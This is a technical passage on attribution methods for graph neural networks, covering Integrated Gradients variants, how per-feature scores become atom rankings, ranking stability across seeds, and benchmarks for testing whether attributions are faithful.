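In the example, the gradient of $x_2$ at the baseline is 0, so $x_2$ moves first and gets a score of 0. This removes the false score in the first function, but also the score $x_2$ should have in the second, where it moves before it has any effect.

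Guided IG keeps completeness, but its path depends on the model. Two models generally have different paths, so the scores for their average may not equal the average of their scores. Each step depends on the one before, so the steps for one input can't run in parallel. The path can also pass through unusual inputs. To limit this, Kapishnikov and colleagues include an option that forces the path back to the straight line at chosen points, called anchors, though it may then encounter the large gradients there again.

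**Integrated Decision Gradients** (IDG), by Walker and colleagues, keeps the straight path but weights each gradient by how fast the output is rising at that position. With $g(\alpha)$ for the output along the path, as before,

$$\mathrm{IDG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

Integrated Decision Gradients (IDG) first runs the model at evenly spaced points along the path to find where the output rises. It then places most of its gradient steps there and multiplies each gradient by the slope of the output at that point, so stretches where the output is flat contribute little or nothing. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs and three models, IDG beat IG, Left IG and Guided IG in all 12 tests that added or deleted pixels.

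IDG scores sum to $\int_0^1 g'(\alpha)^2\,d\alpha$, which usually differs from the change in output, although Walker and colleagues say that IDG satisfies completeness if the output never falls along the path. In the original three-node example, the IDG scores are 0.5, 1 and 1, a total of 2.5 for an output that rises by 1. Signs can also change, because the slope is negative where the output falls, so a feature that pulls the output down gets a positive contribution there.

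IDG also targets a different error from the one in WOMBAT. The false gradients in Patterns 4 and 5 occur near the model's decision threshold, where the output is rising, so IDG gives them extra weight. For the first function in the table, $x_2$'s share of the total rises from 19% with IG to 21% with IDG.

Other weightings of the straight path have a similar drawback. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages IG over baselines on the path itself, which is equivalent to giving later gradients more weight. If the baselines are sampled evenly, the scores sum to the model's output for the input minus its average output along the path. In the three-node example, that total is 0.2 instead of 1.

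**IG²**, by Zhuo and Ge, uses the path described earlier, which moves the input in small steps towards a reference from another class and ends at the baseline. The gradient of the distance between the second-to-last-layer vectors of the current point and the reference sets the direction of each step. IG² then multiplies the gradient of the original prediction at each point by the change made there, and sums the results.

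The table uses $x_1(1+x_2)$ in place of those vectors, and the reference is an input where this expression equals 0. The search lowers $x_1$ faster than $x_2$ and ends at a baseline of about (0, 0.73). Because $x_2$ changes only slightly, it gets a low score in both functions.

With IG², the user cannot state the baseline in advance, and the scores depend on the class of the reference. Zhuo and Ge therefore average over several references, which multiplies the computation. It is also unclear how much the new path itself contributes. Zhuo and Ge compared the scores with expert markings on maps of silicon wafer defects. A straight path reached an AUROC of 0.732 from a black baseline and 0.845 from the IG² baseline, while the full method reached 0.849. On another measure, which adds the highest-ranked pixels back first, the new path raised the result more, from 0.842 to 0.898.

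None of the three methods was tested on graphs in the paper that introduced it. WOMBAT's comparison doesn't include them, and `CaptumExplainer` doesn't support them. One-hot features would pose new problems, because Guided IG could bring the features for an atom's element to their final values before those for its hydrogen count, and nothing in the IG² search keeps a feature between 0 and 1.

The graph-based method by Simpson and colleagues avoids fractional features by stepping from one real node to the next. But they tested it only on node classification, which gives no evidence about motifs in molecules.

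### Looking for path errors

Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output and the gradients along the path instead of relying on the final scores alone. This variant of the earlier batched function returns what such a plot needs:

```python
import torch
from torch_geometric.data import Batch, Data

def path_profile(model, x, x_base, edge_index, target, steps=200):
    alphas = (torch.arange(steps) + 0.5) / steps
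    copies = Batch.from_data_list([
        Data(x=x_base + a * (x - x_base), edge_index=edge_index)
        for a in alphas
    ])
    copies.x.requires_grad_()
    out = model(copies.x, copies.edge_index, copies.batch)[:, target]
    grad, = torch.autograd.grad(out.sum(), copies.x)
    parts = (x - x_base) * grad.view(steps, *x.shape)
    return alphas, out.detach(), parts.sum(dim=-1)
```

The last result has one row per step and one column per atom. The average of a column is that atom's IG score. If most of the score comes from a narrow spike, as with the methyl in Pattern 4, it is worth checking separately.

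To check the atom's score, a user has to remove the atom from the complete graph and from several reduced versions of it, and see whether the prediction changes each time. An unchanged prediction on the complete graph alone doesn't prove that the score is wrong. In the original three-node model, removing either neighbour changes nothing, but only because the other is enough on its own. In the function at the start of this section, however, $x_2$ makes no difference whichever other features are present.

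Shapley values automate this comparison by averaging a feature's effect over many such versions, without using fractional values. They give $x_1$ and $x_2$ the correct scores of 1 and 0. On larger graphs, however, sampling introduces errors. With 100 samples per molecule, Shapley value sampling ranked the atoms perfectly in 60 of 100 Pattern 4 molecules, compared with 85% for IG. Matuszek and colleagues found that taking more samples improved the Shapley results.

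## From attribution scores to a ranking

The earlier 20-atom molecule has 4,000 feature scores and 42 edge scores, but most users want a short list of important atoms, genes or features. Each choice made when turning scores into a list can change the order, even when every score is exact.

### One score per node

Suppose node A has feature scores of +0.5 and −0.4, and node B has +0.2 and +0.1. Four common rules combine them as follows:

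| Rule | A | B | First | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 0.1 | 0.3 | B | How far does the node as a whole move the output from its baseline value? |
| Absolute sum | 0.9 | 0.3 | A | How strongly do the node's features act on the output, in either direction? |
| Euclidean norm | 0.64 | 0.22 | A | The same, with extra weight on large single scores |
| Sum of positive scores | 0.5 | 0.3 | A | How much evidence for the prediction does the node contain? |

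With IG, only the signed sums satisfy completeness. They total 0.4, which equals the change in the output, while the absolute sums total 1.2. A chemist who asks which atom makes the model predict "toxic" therefore needs the signed sum. The absolute sum is better for finding atoms that affect the output at all, because A has two strong effects that offset each other in its signed sum.

Some tests also depend on the sign of the scores, so taking absolute values would make them meaningless. For example, *Structure-Aware Compound-Protein Affinity Prediction via Graph Neural Networks with Group Lasso Regularization* (2025) compares two similar compounds by averaging the scores of the atoms they don't share, then checks whether the more active compound has the higher average.

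One-hot codes are a special case. In the earlier linear model with a carbon baseline, moving a constant from the element weights to the bias left a nitrogen atom's signed sum at 0.5. But if the constant is 10, the absolute sum rises from 0.7 (0.1 + 0.6) to 19.3 (9.9 + 9.4). It is therefore safer to add up the attributions within each one-hot code with their signs first, and to take absolute values only when combining different properties, such as element and hydrogen count.

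This doesn't work with plain gradients. The signed gradients in the earlier element table sum to 1.0, but that sum is the effect of raising all five element positions at once, which is impossible for any atom.

### Moving edge scores to nodes

If a run also scores edges but the final list contains only nodes, the ranking needs another rule to convert edge scores into node scores. *Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (Rao, Zheng and Yang, 2021) splits each edge's score equally between the two atoms it connects.

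In the joint run on the three-node example, the target's feature scored 0.297, and each neighbour's feature and each edge scored 0.176. Splitting each edge's score equally between its two nodes gives the target 0.473 and each neighbour 0.264. If each edge's full score goes to the node that sends the message, the target keeps 0.297 and each neighbour gets 0.352. Both sets of scores total 1, but the first ranks the target above its neighbours and the second ranks it below them.

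The equal split also favours well-connected nodes, since a carbon with four bonds receives a share of the score from four edges and a fluorine from only one. If the bonds matter, ranking them separately is clearer.

### What PyG's plot shows

PyG's `visualize_feature_importance()` draws a bar chart of feature importance. According to PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.explanation*, the function adds up each feature's signed scores over all nodes, sorts the sums from largest to smallest, and draws them on an axis that starts at 0.

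If A and B have the same two features, the first feature's scores sum to 0.7 and the second's to −0.3, so the second bar lies outside the plot. PyG's tutorial sets `top_k=10`, and because the function sorts by signed value, the features that lower the output most are the first it drops. A feature that scores +0.5 in one atom and −0.5 in another sums to 0.

The sums also grow with the number of nodes that have a feature. Fifteen carbons with 0.04 each add up to 0.6 and outrank a single nitrogen with 0.5. In a heterogeneous graph, the function puts the features of all node types in one list, so the features of a type with many nodes tend to rank higher.

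Small scores are hard to see, because the axis extends 0.3 beyond the largest sum and the labels have three decimals. If the explained output is a probability close to 1, every bar may look like zero. Computing the ranking directly avoids these problems:

```python
mask = explanation.node_mask            # [nodes, features]
net = mask.sum(dim=0)                   # the values PyG plots
strength = mask.abs().mean(dim=0)       # mean absolute score
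order = strength.argsort(descending=True)
```

PyG's thresholds also ignore the magnitude of negative scores. The `topk` setting keeps the *k* largest entries in the whole table of nodes and features, not the *k* best nodes. With *k* = 2, it keeps A's 0.5 and B's 0.2 but sets A's −0.4 to 0, even though −0.4 has the second-largest magnitude. Summing the remaining scores per node ranks A first, whereas summing the original signed scores ranks B first.

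The `topk_hard` setting replaces the selected entries with 1. If only six scores are positive and *k* is 10, it can select four entries with a score of 0 and mark them as fully important.

`get_explanation_subgraph()` keeps nodes whose signed sum is above 0, and `get_complement_subgraph()` keeps those whose sum is exactly 0. A node with a negative sum, such as an atom that strongly lowers the prediction, is therefore in neither subgraph. These rules suit GNNExplainer, whose mask values lie between 0 and 1, better than they suit IG.

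### Thresholds, normalisation and ties

A fixed threshold treats small and large graphs differently. If the output rises by 1 and that rise is attributed equally to ten atoms, each scores 0.1. With forty atoms, each scores 0.025. A threshold of 0.05 selects every atom in the small molecule and none in the large one.

Dividing a graph's scores by its largest absolute score removes this difference, but some atom always scores 1 or −1, even if the prediction barely differs from the baseline's. Dividing by the signed total gives each atom's share of the change, but this fails when the total is small. For example, two atoms with scores of 1.00 and −0.99 would get shares of 100 and −99.

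Normalisation also changes what an average over graphs means. Suppose a nitro group scores 4 in one molecule and 0.04 in another, and is the top-ranked group in both. Without normalisation, the average comes almost entirely from the first molecule. Dividing each molecule's scores by the largest among them makes both molecules count equally, so the average shows how often the group ranks first rather than how much it changes the output.

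A top-*k* list needs no threshold but has trouble with ties. In the earlier cyclopropane example, all three carbons score 0.6, so a top-2 list leaves one out, and which one depends only on the order of the atoms in the file. *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) attributes this problem to the reporting step, not to the quality of the model. A better trained network would have the same ties. Listing every atom that ties with the last one selected solves the problem here.

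### Global feature rankings

A global ranking combines the scores of many nodes or graphs to show which features a model uses in general. *GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) builds one for node classifiers from Captum's IG. For each class, it chooses ten nodes whose internal vectors lie far apart, averages the absolute score of each feature over those nodes, and keeps the top 20 features. Its claim that the averages add up to the mean change in the output is true only if no score is negative.

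On Cora, where nodes are papers and features are words, the model's accuracy was 0.793 with only the features selected by mean score, compared with 0.741 for the maximum and 0.338 for the median. Most words occur in few papers, and a word that occurs in four of ten papers has a median score of 0, however much the model relies on it.

The ranking can depend heavily on which nodes are used to compute it. Sahoo and Mishra took one trained model per dataset, drew ten random nodes per class five times, and ranked features by input × gradient each time. They compared the resulting top-20 lists by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. The average on Cora was 0.19, so two lists shared only about six features. Their own selection rule scores 1 because it picks the same nodes every time, so the score doesn't show that the ranking is any less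 sensitive to the choice of nodes. On Cora, the random draws also retained slightly more accuracy than the rule (0.776 against 0.756).

**Differences in scale** can put an unhelpful feature at the top. Suppose a model computes $F = 0.1g_1 + 0.5g_2$ from the activity of two genes. Gene 1 is either 9.9 or 10.1, and gene 2 is either 0 or 1, each half of the time. The mean absolute IG scores are:

| Baseline | Gene 1 | Gene 2 |
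|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Gene 1 ranks first with a zero baseline, although it hardly contributes to the differences between predictions. Standardising the inputs before training and keeping the zero baseline has the same effect as the second row.

**Correlated features** make the order partly arbitrary. If two words always occur together, a linear model can give them weights of 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 3 and −2, and its predictions will be the same. Ranked by absolute value, an unrelated word with a score of 0.6 would come second, first or third, depending on which of these weights training produced. The pair's signed total is 1 in all three models, so scoring correlated features as a group gives a steadier ranking. The grouping has to come from the data, because the attributions don't show which features occur together.

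### Stability across seeds and architectures

Training the same network again with another random seed often changes the list considerably. Sahoo and Mishra trained four architectures on 13 datasets with five seeds each, which also changed the data splits. These are the average Jaccard similarities between the top-20 lists for some of the datasets:

| Dataset | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
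| Cora | 0.902 | 0.291 | 0.334 | 0.206 |
| Coauthor-Physics | 0.128 | 0.099 | 0.164 | 0.120 |
| Photo | 0.082 | 0.091 | 0.126 | 0.951 |
| Squirrel | 0.038 | 0.199 | 0.239 | 1.000 |
| Texas | 0.549 | 0.395 | 0.572 | 0.305 |

In 41 of the 52 combinations, two seeds agreed on fewer than ten of the 20 features on average. That is still far more than chance, since two random lists of 20 from Cora's 1,433 words would share 0.3 words on average.

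The perfect score for GIN on Squirrel is misleading. With only the selected features, that model's accuracy was 0.200, which is chance level for five classes. GIN on Photo scored 0.951, but its accuracy was also close to chance. A ranking by how often each feature occurs in a class would also be perfectly stable, because it doesn't use the model.

Agreement between architectures varied just as much. On Texas, at least three of the four architectures agreed on 53% of a top-20 list, compared with 4% on Squirrel.

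Coarser summaries tend to be more stable across seeds. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applied gradient attribution to neural networks that plan delivery routes, with four seeds per network. Two seeds gave the same most important node only about half of the time, but the same most important family of features in 63% to 99% of cases, depending on the network. Many nodes had similar scores, so small differences could reorder them.

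A ranking can also be more stable overall than at the top. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) measured how much each gene's percentile rank varied across seeds. The typical standard deviation was about 0.1 for IG and 0.12 to 0.16 for DeepSHAP, an approximation of Shapley values, compared with 0.278 for unrelated rankings. But in a list of 10,000 genes, a standard deviation of 0.1 corresponds to 1,000 places, so a short list of top genes could still change a lot. The result concerns gene rankings in general and gives little evidence about the effect of message passing.

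An early study used stability to choose a model. In *GLAMOUR*, Mohapatra, An and Gómez-Bombarelli (2021) predicted whether glycans (chains of sugars) trigger an immune response. Their five architectures were almost equally accurate, with AUROCs between 0.985 and 0.992, so accuracy was no basis for preferring one explanation. They trained 25 versions of each architecture and chose the combination of architecture and attribution method with the most consistent results, which was IG on Attentive FP, a graph attention model.

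This is a reasonable tie-breaker, but a method can be consistently wrong. The top-ranked sugars, such as xylose, are rare in humans, which fits experiments on immunity. That agreement supports the biological conclusion more than the attributions' faithfulness to the model.

Two seeds can produce models that use different features, and a faithful attribution method should then give different rankings, so unstable rankings don't always mean that the method has failed. Scoring correlated features together and checking the score gaps between neighbouring ranks helps to distinguish this case from arbitrary reordering.

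### Small changes to the input

A chemist can draw the same molecule in several ways, for example with a hydrogen or a charge on a different atom. *Aligning Molecular Graph Explanations with Chemical Identity via InChIfied Invariants* (Guidotti and Puglioli, 2026) computed IG for 10,000 pairs of equivalent drawings and compared the atom rankings by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. "Lowest tenth" is the tau that 10% of the pairs fall below.

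| Task | Model | Median tau | Lowest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinTox (drug toxicity) | Neural fingerprints | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| ClinTox (drug toxicity) | Attentive FP | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| HIV (antiviral activity) | Neural fingerprints | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| HIV (antiviral activity) | Attentive FP | 0.68 | 0.35 |

Without ties, a tau of 0.68 means that 16% of the atom pairs swap order. Part of this comes from changes in the models' predictions. On the HIV task, the predicted probability varied by more than 0.3 between drawings for over a tenth of the molecules, so a faithful explanation would have to change too.

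Guidotti and Puglioli's remedy is to use atom and bond features that are the same for almost all equivalent drawings, so the predictions and rankings for those drawings also agree. They point out that this makes the explanations consistent but not necessarily good.

### What a reported ranking should disclose

Sarpong and Commey trace eight common failures of attribution methods to their causes and suggest a remedy for each:

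| Failure | Cause | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Gradient near 0 at the input | IG with many steps, or DeepLIFT |
| Shattered gradients | Gradients of deep networks vary like noise between nearby inputs | Average over noisy copies of the input |
| Baseline sensitivity | The answer depends on the baseline | Report it, or average over several |
| Correlated features | The method combines values that don't occur together | Shapley values that account for the correlation |
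| Unrealistic inputs | The model never saw such inputs in training | Generate realistic replacements |
| Causal misreading | Scores describe associations | Use an explicit causal model |
| Adversarial manipulation | A tiny change alters the scores but not the prediction | Smooth the attributions |
| Disagreement between methods | Methods differ in baseline, path or meaning of absence | Keep these the same when comparing |

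The table doesn't list IG among the methods affected by unrealistic inputs, although Sarpong and Commey mention the problem in their worked example of IG. The problem is hard to avoid on graphs because IG's path includes fractional atoms and edges.

They also propose a ten-item reporting checklist. The right-hand column below applies it to an invented ranking of atoms:

| Item | What to report | Example |
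|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model, training data and explained output | GIN trained on toxicity data, "toxic" logit |
| R2 | Definition of a feature, and any change to the scores before display | Signed sum of 200 feature scores per atom, no normalisation |
| R3 | Baseline | All atom features 0, edges unchanged |
| R4 | Meaning of an absent feature | Feature at its baseline value |
| R5 | Path and number of steps | Straight line, 200 steps |
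| R6 | Axioms that hold and don't hold | Completeness holds for the atom sums |
| R7 | Approximation error, samples and seeds | Convergence delta below 1% of the change in the logit |
| R8 | Sanity checks | Ranking changes when the weights are random |
| R9 | One measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Fall in the logit without the top three atoms, tau between equivalent drawings |
| R10 | Failures likely in this setting | Fractional atoms on the path |

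Sarpong and Commey propose the checklist, which is not an agreed standard. Item R2 matters most for a ranking and is easy to overlook. They don't state in either of their two worked examples whether the scores are signed or how they were combined.

The checklist also barely covers variation from training. The seeds in R7 are for the attribution method's own sampling, and Sarpong and Commey leave the uncertainty from training the model as an open problem. Because the lists changed so much between seeds in Sahoo and Mishra's experiments, researchers who publish a global ranking should report how much the lists from several trained models overlap. They should also report how many nodes or graphs they used, how they chose them, which features are strongly correlated, and how they handled ties at the cut-off.

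## Testing whether attributions are faithful

Nobody can look up the correct attribution scores for a trained network. *Zorro* (2021), which presents an explanation method for GNNs, compares collecting them to asking the model what it was thinking. Researchers therefore test attributions indirectly, in four main ways:

| Test | What the scores are compared with | Why a faithful attribution might still do badly |
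|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The change in the prediction when inputs are removed | The model reacts to the unusual graph that remains |
| Weight randomisation | Scores from the same network with random weights | The shape of the graph determines both rankings |
| Ground truth on a trained model | The atoms that decide the label | The model uses other atoms |
| Model with a known rule | The atoms that the rule uses | The tester's list of correct atoms leaves out something the model uses |

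### Fidelity

Fidelity tests need no correct answer. The tester turns the scores for graph $G_i$ into a subgraph $S_i$, for example the top-ranked edges, and runs the model on the graph without $S_i$ and on $S_i$ alone. If $f(G)_y$ is the probability of class $y$, the two measures over $N$ graphs are

$$\mathrm{Fid}_+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(G_i \setminus S_i)_{y_i}\big) \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(S_i)_{y_i}\big)$$

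A high $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ means that the model's prediction depends on the explanation, and a low $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ means that the explanation alone is enough to reproduce the prediction. Some researchers report the difference, $\mathrm{Fid}_\Delta = \mathrm{Fid}_+ - \mathrm{Fid}_-$. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives a "characterization score", the harmonic mean of $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ and $1 - \mathrm{Fid}_-$.

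In the three-node example, the output is 1 with either edge or both, and 0.5 with neither. Treating it as a probability gives these results:

| Explanation | $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ | $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ | $\mathrm{Fid}_\Delta$ | Characterization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edges | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| First edge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both edges | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

The first edge is enough on its own, but the model doesn't need it because the second edge can replace it. The whole graph is the best explanation by every measure. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, point out that this is always true because fidelity ignores the size of the explanation. A fair comparison therefore needs explanations of the same size.

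The main objection to testing attributions by removing parts of a graph is that removal creates graphs unlike the training data. In MUTAG, a small dataset of molecules labelled as mutagenic or not, the accepted explanation is often a nitro group, which has two bonds. No molecule in the dataset looks like a nitro group alone. Training makes a classifier accurate on typical graphs, so its output for such a fragment may be a poor measure of the evidence in that fragment.

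Zheng and colleagues' remedy is to remove only a random part of the explanation, or of the rest of the graph. Let $E_\alpha$ keep each edge with probability $\alpha$. For one graph, the robust measures are

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G)_y - f(G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(S))_y\big] \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G)_y - f(S \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus S))_y\big]$$

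Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the ordinary measures. Zheng and colleagues used $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$, so each modified graph loses about a tenth of either the explanation's edges or the other edges. They averaged over 50 random samples.

To test the measures, they took the known motif in each graph and damaged it by deleting some of its edges and adding wrong ones. A good measure should fall as the damage grows, which gives a rank correlation of −1 between the two. These are the correlations for $\mathrm{Fid}_\Delta$:

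| Dataset | GCN, ordinary | GCN, robust | GIN, ordinary | GIN, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.105 | −0.990 | −0.286 | −1.000 |
| Tree-Grid | −0.781 | −1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BA-2motifs | −0.990 | −1.000 | −1.000 | −1.000 |
| MUTAG | −0.105 | −1.000 | −0.990 | −1.000 |

The robust measure was almost perfect in seven of the eight cases. For GIN on Tree-Grid, both versions gave better scores to worse explanations. Zheng and colleagues suspect that GIN generalises poorly on that task. The model may also not use the grid at all, which would violate the experiment's assumption that every model relies on the planted motif.

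Robust fidelity stays close to the full graph, so, like a plain gradient, it can miss evidence that the graph contains twice. In the three-node example, removing each edge with probability 0.1 lowers the output only when both disappear, which happens in 1% of samples. The score for the explanation with both edges falls from 0.5 to 0.005, and a run of 50 samples has a 60% chance of giving exactly 0.

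Other evidence suggests that ordinary removal can work. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) scores explanations by combining how often removing an explanation changes the predicted class with how often the explanation alone preserves it. On three datasets with known motifs, this score correlated strongly with accuracy against those motifs. One of these datasets was Tree-Cycles, where Zheng and colleagues found ordinary fidelity unreliable, so the dataset alone doesn't explain the different results. The two papers used different scores, and Zheng and colleagues tested theirs on artificially damaged motifs.

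Another approach is to retrain the model on the reduced graphs, so that they no longer differ from its training data. *GInX-Eval* (2023), which evaluates saliency and IG among other methods, fine-tunes the model after removal. The result therefore describes a slightly different model from the one the attribution explained.

*GInX-Eval* also compares each method with three artificial rankings: a random one, the ground truth, and the ground truth inverted. The same comparison can check any fidelity measure on data where the ground truth is known. A measure that doesn't score the true ranking best and the inverted one worst is a poor guide when the ground truth is unknown.

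### Randomising the weights

If a network with random weights produces the same attribution ranking as the trained one, the ranking can't show what the model learned in training. This concern began with image networks. He and Mishne cite work by Adebayo and colleagues showing that some attribution methods for these networks behave much like edge detectors. The resulting attributions look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects, which are in the picture whatever the network has learned.

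This function makes a copy of a model with new random weights:

```python
import copy
import torch

def random_copy(model, seed):
    torch.manual_seed(seed)
    fresh = copy.deepcopy(model)
    for module in fresh.modules():
        if hasattr(module, 'reset_parameters'):
            module.reset_parameters()
    return fresh.eval()
```

PyG's layers and PyTorch's linear layers have a `reset_parameters` method. User-defined modules without this method keep their trained weights, so it is worth checking that the predictions change after a reset.

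On graphs, the rankings can agree without the attribution method being at fault. Input × gradient and IG with a zero baseline both give 0 to every feature whose value is 0, so in the WOMBAT encoding at least 99% of the attribution table is identical before and after randomisation. The comparison should therefore use atom scores or only the non-zero features.

The shape of the graph also affects attributions. In the earlier chain of three atoms with one averaging layer, saliency ranks the middle atom first for any non-zero value of the model's single weight.

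If the attribution ranking changes when the model changes, the method has passed only a minimal test, because a method that returned random noise for each new model would also pass.

### Ground truth on trained models

A benchmark with ground truth starts from a rule, such as "positive if the molecule contains a benzene ring". Researchers label graphs by the rule, train a GNN on them, and check whether the attributions rank the ring's atoms above the others. The usual measure of this ranking is AUROC, as in WOMBAT.

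Matuszek and colleagues cite Faber and colleagues (2021) for the main objection, that the comparison assumes the model uses the intended motif. If a trained model has instead learned a shortcut, as it may have, a faithful attribution would highlight the shortcut and score poorly.

*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) discusses a popular test in which the motif is a "house", a square with a triangle on top. The house led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so did the square or the triangle alone. If a model uses only the triangle, an attribution that gives 1 to the triangle's three nodes and 0 to everything else is perfectly faithful. But its AUROC against the whole house is only 0.8, because the house's other two nodes tie with the background.

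*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* proposes defining the ground-truth explanation separately for each GNN, as the most compact motif found to produce the prediction in that model.

Another way to test faithfulness is to write the model's rule by hand, as in WOMBAT. The True-to-the-Model benchmarks of 2024 and 2025 do this for node classification. According to Matuszek and colleagues, they test explanation methods on classifiers with hard-coded logic, in three tasks on synthetic graphs. Because the rule is written by hand, we know what the model uses, but such a classifier may not behave like a trained network.

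### Early benchmarks on molecules

McCloskey and colleagues were among the first to use this design in chemistry. In a 2019 paper, they labelled molecules by artificial binding rules, trained a GNN on each rule, and used IG to check whether it had learned the rule. Some models predicted held-out molecules perfectly, but their attributions pointed to the wrong atoms. The researchers then built molecules that exploited the false patterns, and the models misclassified them, which confirmed that the models were at fault and that IG had revealed dataset biases that accuracy could not.

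Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues (2020) compared attribution methods across several tasks and architectures. According to *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity* (Henderson, Clevert and Montanari, 2021), class activation mapping (CAM) consistently did best. CAM multiplies an atom's final vector by the weights of the output layer, so it suits models in which a mean readout feeds a single linear layer.

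Henderson and colleagues reran three of the tasks with CAM and related methods, 80 times per combination of model and task. The benzene task is the rule above. The "three groups" task asks whether a molecule contains an amine, an ether and a benzene ring. The last is a regression task, scored by correlation instead of AUROC. These are the results for ordinary training:

| Method | Benzene, GCN | Benzene, GAT | Three groups, GCN | Three groups, GAT | Regression, GCN | Regression, GAT |
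|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.614 | 0.613 | 0.500 | 0.495 | −0.086 | −0.093 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.678 | 0.670 | 0.475 | 0.476 | 0.130 | 0.071 |
| CAM | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.621 | 0.691 | 0.268 | 0.221 |

CAM goes from nearly perfect to mediocre when the rule requires three groups instead of one. Random attributions reach 0.61 on the benzene task, probably because the evaluation counts only the best-matching ring when a molecule has several, so 0.5 is not always the right baseline.

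Results on the regression task may reflect the choice of ground truth more than the quality of the attribution methods. The model predicts measured solubility, but the "correct" atom scores come from a formula for logP, a related property that describes how a compound divides between water and octanol. Henderson and colleagues doubt that the formula explains solubility well, and they add that in the original comparison only IG seemed to do slightly better than the other methods on this task.

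Their own proposal adds two penalties to the model's training. One pushes the atoms' final vectors to be orthonormal, and the other concentrates the output weights on a few dimensions. Using both raised Grad-CAM's score for GAT on benzene from 0.670 to 0.716, and CAM's score for GCN on the three groups from 0.621 to 0.646. The attribution methods had not changed, so a benchmark score depends on the model as well as the method.

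Rao and colleagues moved towards real properties, with six datasets at three levels of difficulty:

- **One substructure.** The models detect a benzene ring or a three-membered ring.
- **Many substructures.** The labels are measured toxicity, and the ground truth consists of structural alerts, fragments that chemists associate with it. There are 46 alerts for mutagenicity and 12 for liver damage.
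- **Property cliffs.** The ground truth is the small structural difference between two similar molecules with very different properties.

Rao and colleagues concluded that input × gradient and IG were generally the best methods, ahead of CAM, Grad-CAM and attention weights. On property cliffs, most methods failed, with F1 scores between 0.104 and 0.294. The models also predicted poorly there, with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.62 on one of the two datasets, so the low F1 scores don't show that the attribution methods were at fault.

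The liver dataset shows the opposite problem, where attributions match the alerts even though the models predict poorly. The attributions had an accuracy of 0.835 to 0.938, but the models classified only 38% to 43% of compounds correctly. Always guessing the largest of the three classes would be right for 39%. A model this weak is very unlikely to be using the alerts, and the attributions may score well only because most atoms belong to no alert.

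### B-XAIC

In *B-XAIC Dataset*, Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) built a larger benchmark from 50,000 real molecules and seven rules. Three rules test for boron, phosphorus and a halogen, respectively. The other four test for an indole (a benzene ring fused to a five-membered ring with a nitrogen), any of 480 fragments known to interfere with laboratory screens (called PAINS), more than four rings, and a ring of more than six atoms.

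They checked whether the models used the intended atoms by changing those atoms to carbon. If the model relies on them, it should no longer recognise the pattern, and its F1 score against the original labels should collapse:

| Task | F1, original molecules | F1 after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Boron | 99.80 | 0.00 |
| Phosphorus | 99.91 | 0.86 |
| Halogens | 99.97 | 0.18 |
| Indole | 99.33 | 8.55 |
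| PAINS | 94.02 | 39.63 |

This is good evidence for the single-atom tasks. For PAINS, the model still recognised many molecules without the fragments' original elements, so it may partly use something else. The indole result is weaker than it looks because eight of the pattern's nine atoms are already carbon. The change therefore replaces only the nitrogen and can't show that the model uses both rings.

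B-XAIC measures two things. In molecules where only part of the structure matters, it uses AUROC. In molecules where no part matters more than another, it asks whether any atom's score is an outlier, by the interquartile rule that WOMBAT later adopted. These are the averages over the tasks for a GIN model:

| Method | Molecules without outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Input × gradient | 0.54 | 0.83 |
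| Integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Deconvolution | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| SubgraphX | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.98 | 0.76 |

The gradient methods find patterns best, but they often single out an atom when there is no pattern to find. IG does no better than saliency on either measure. For edges, IG scored 0.32 and 0.70. PGExplainer had the highest AUROC, 0.72, but almost always produced outliers.

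Proszewska and colleagues call the outliers spurious, but some may be faithful. In a molecule without boron, the output can still be more sensitive to one atom than to another because of their positions in the graph, and saliency measures this sensitivity. The rule also doesn't account for the size of the scores. If more than three quarters of a molecule's atoms have the same score, the interquartile range is 0, and an atom that differs by 0.001 counts as an outlier.

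Proszewska and colleagues' results for patterns that are present are harder to dismiss. In the PAINS and large-ring results they highlight, all but one of the scores changed by at most 0.06 when they counted only correct predictions, so the models' wrong predictions don't explain the attribution errors. They acknowledge that even these checks can't guarantee that a model uses only the intended structure.

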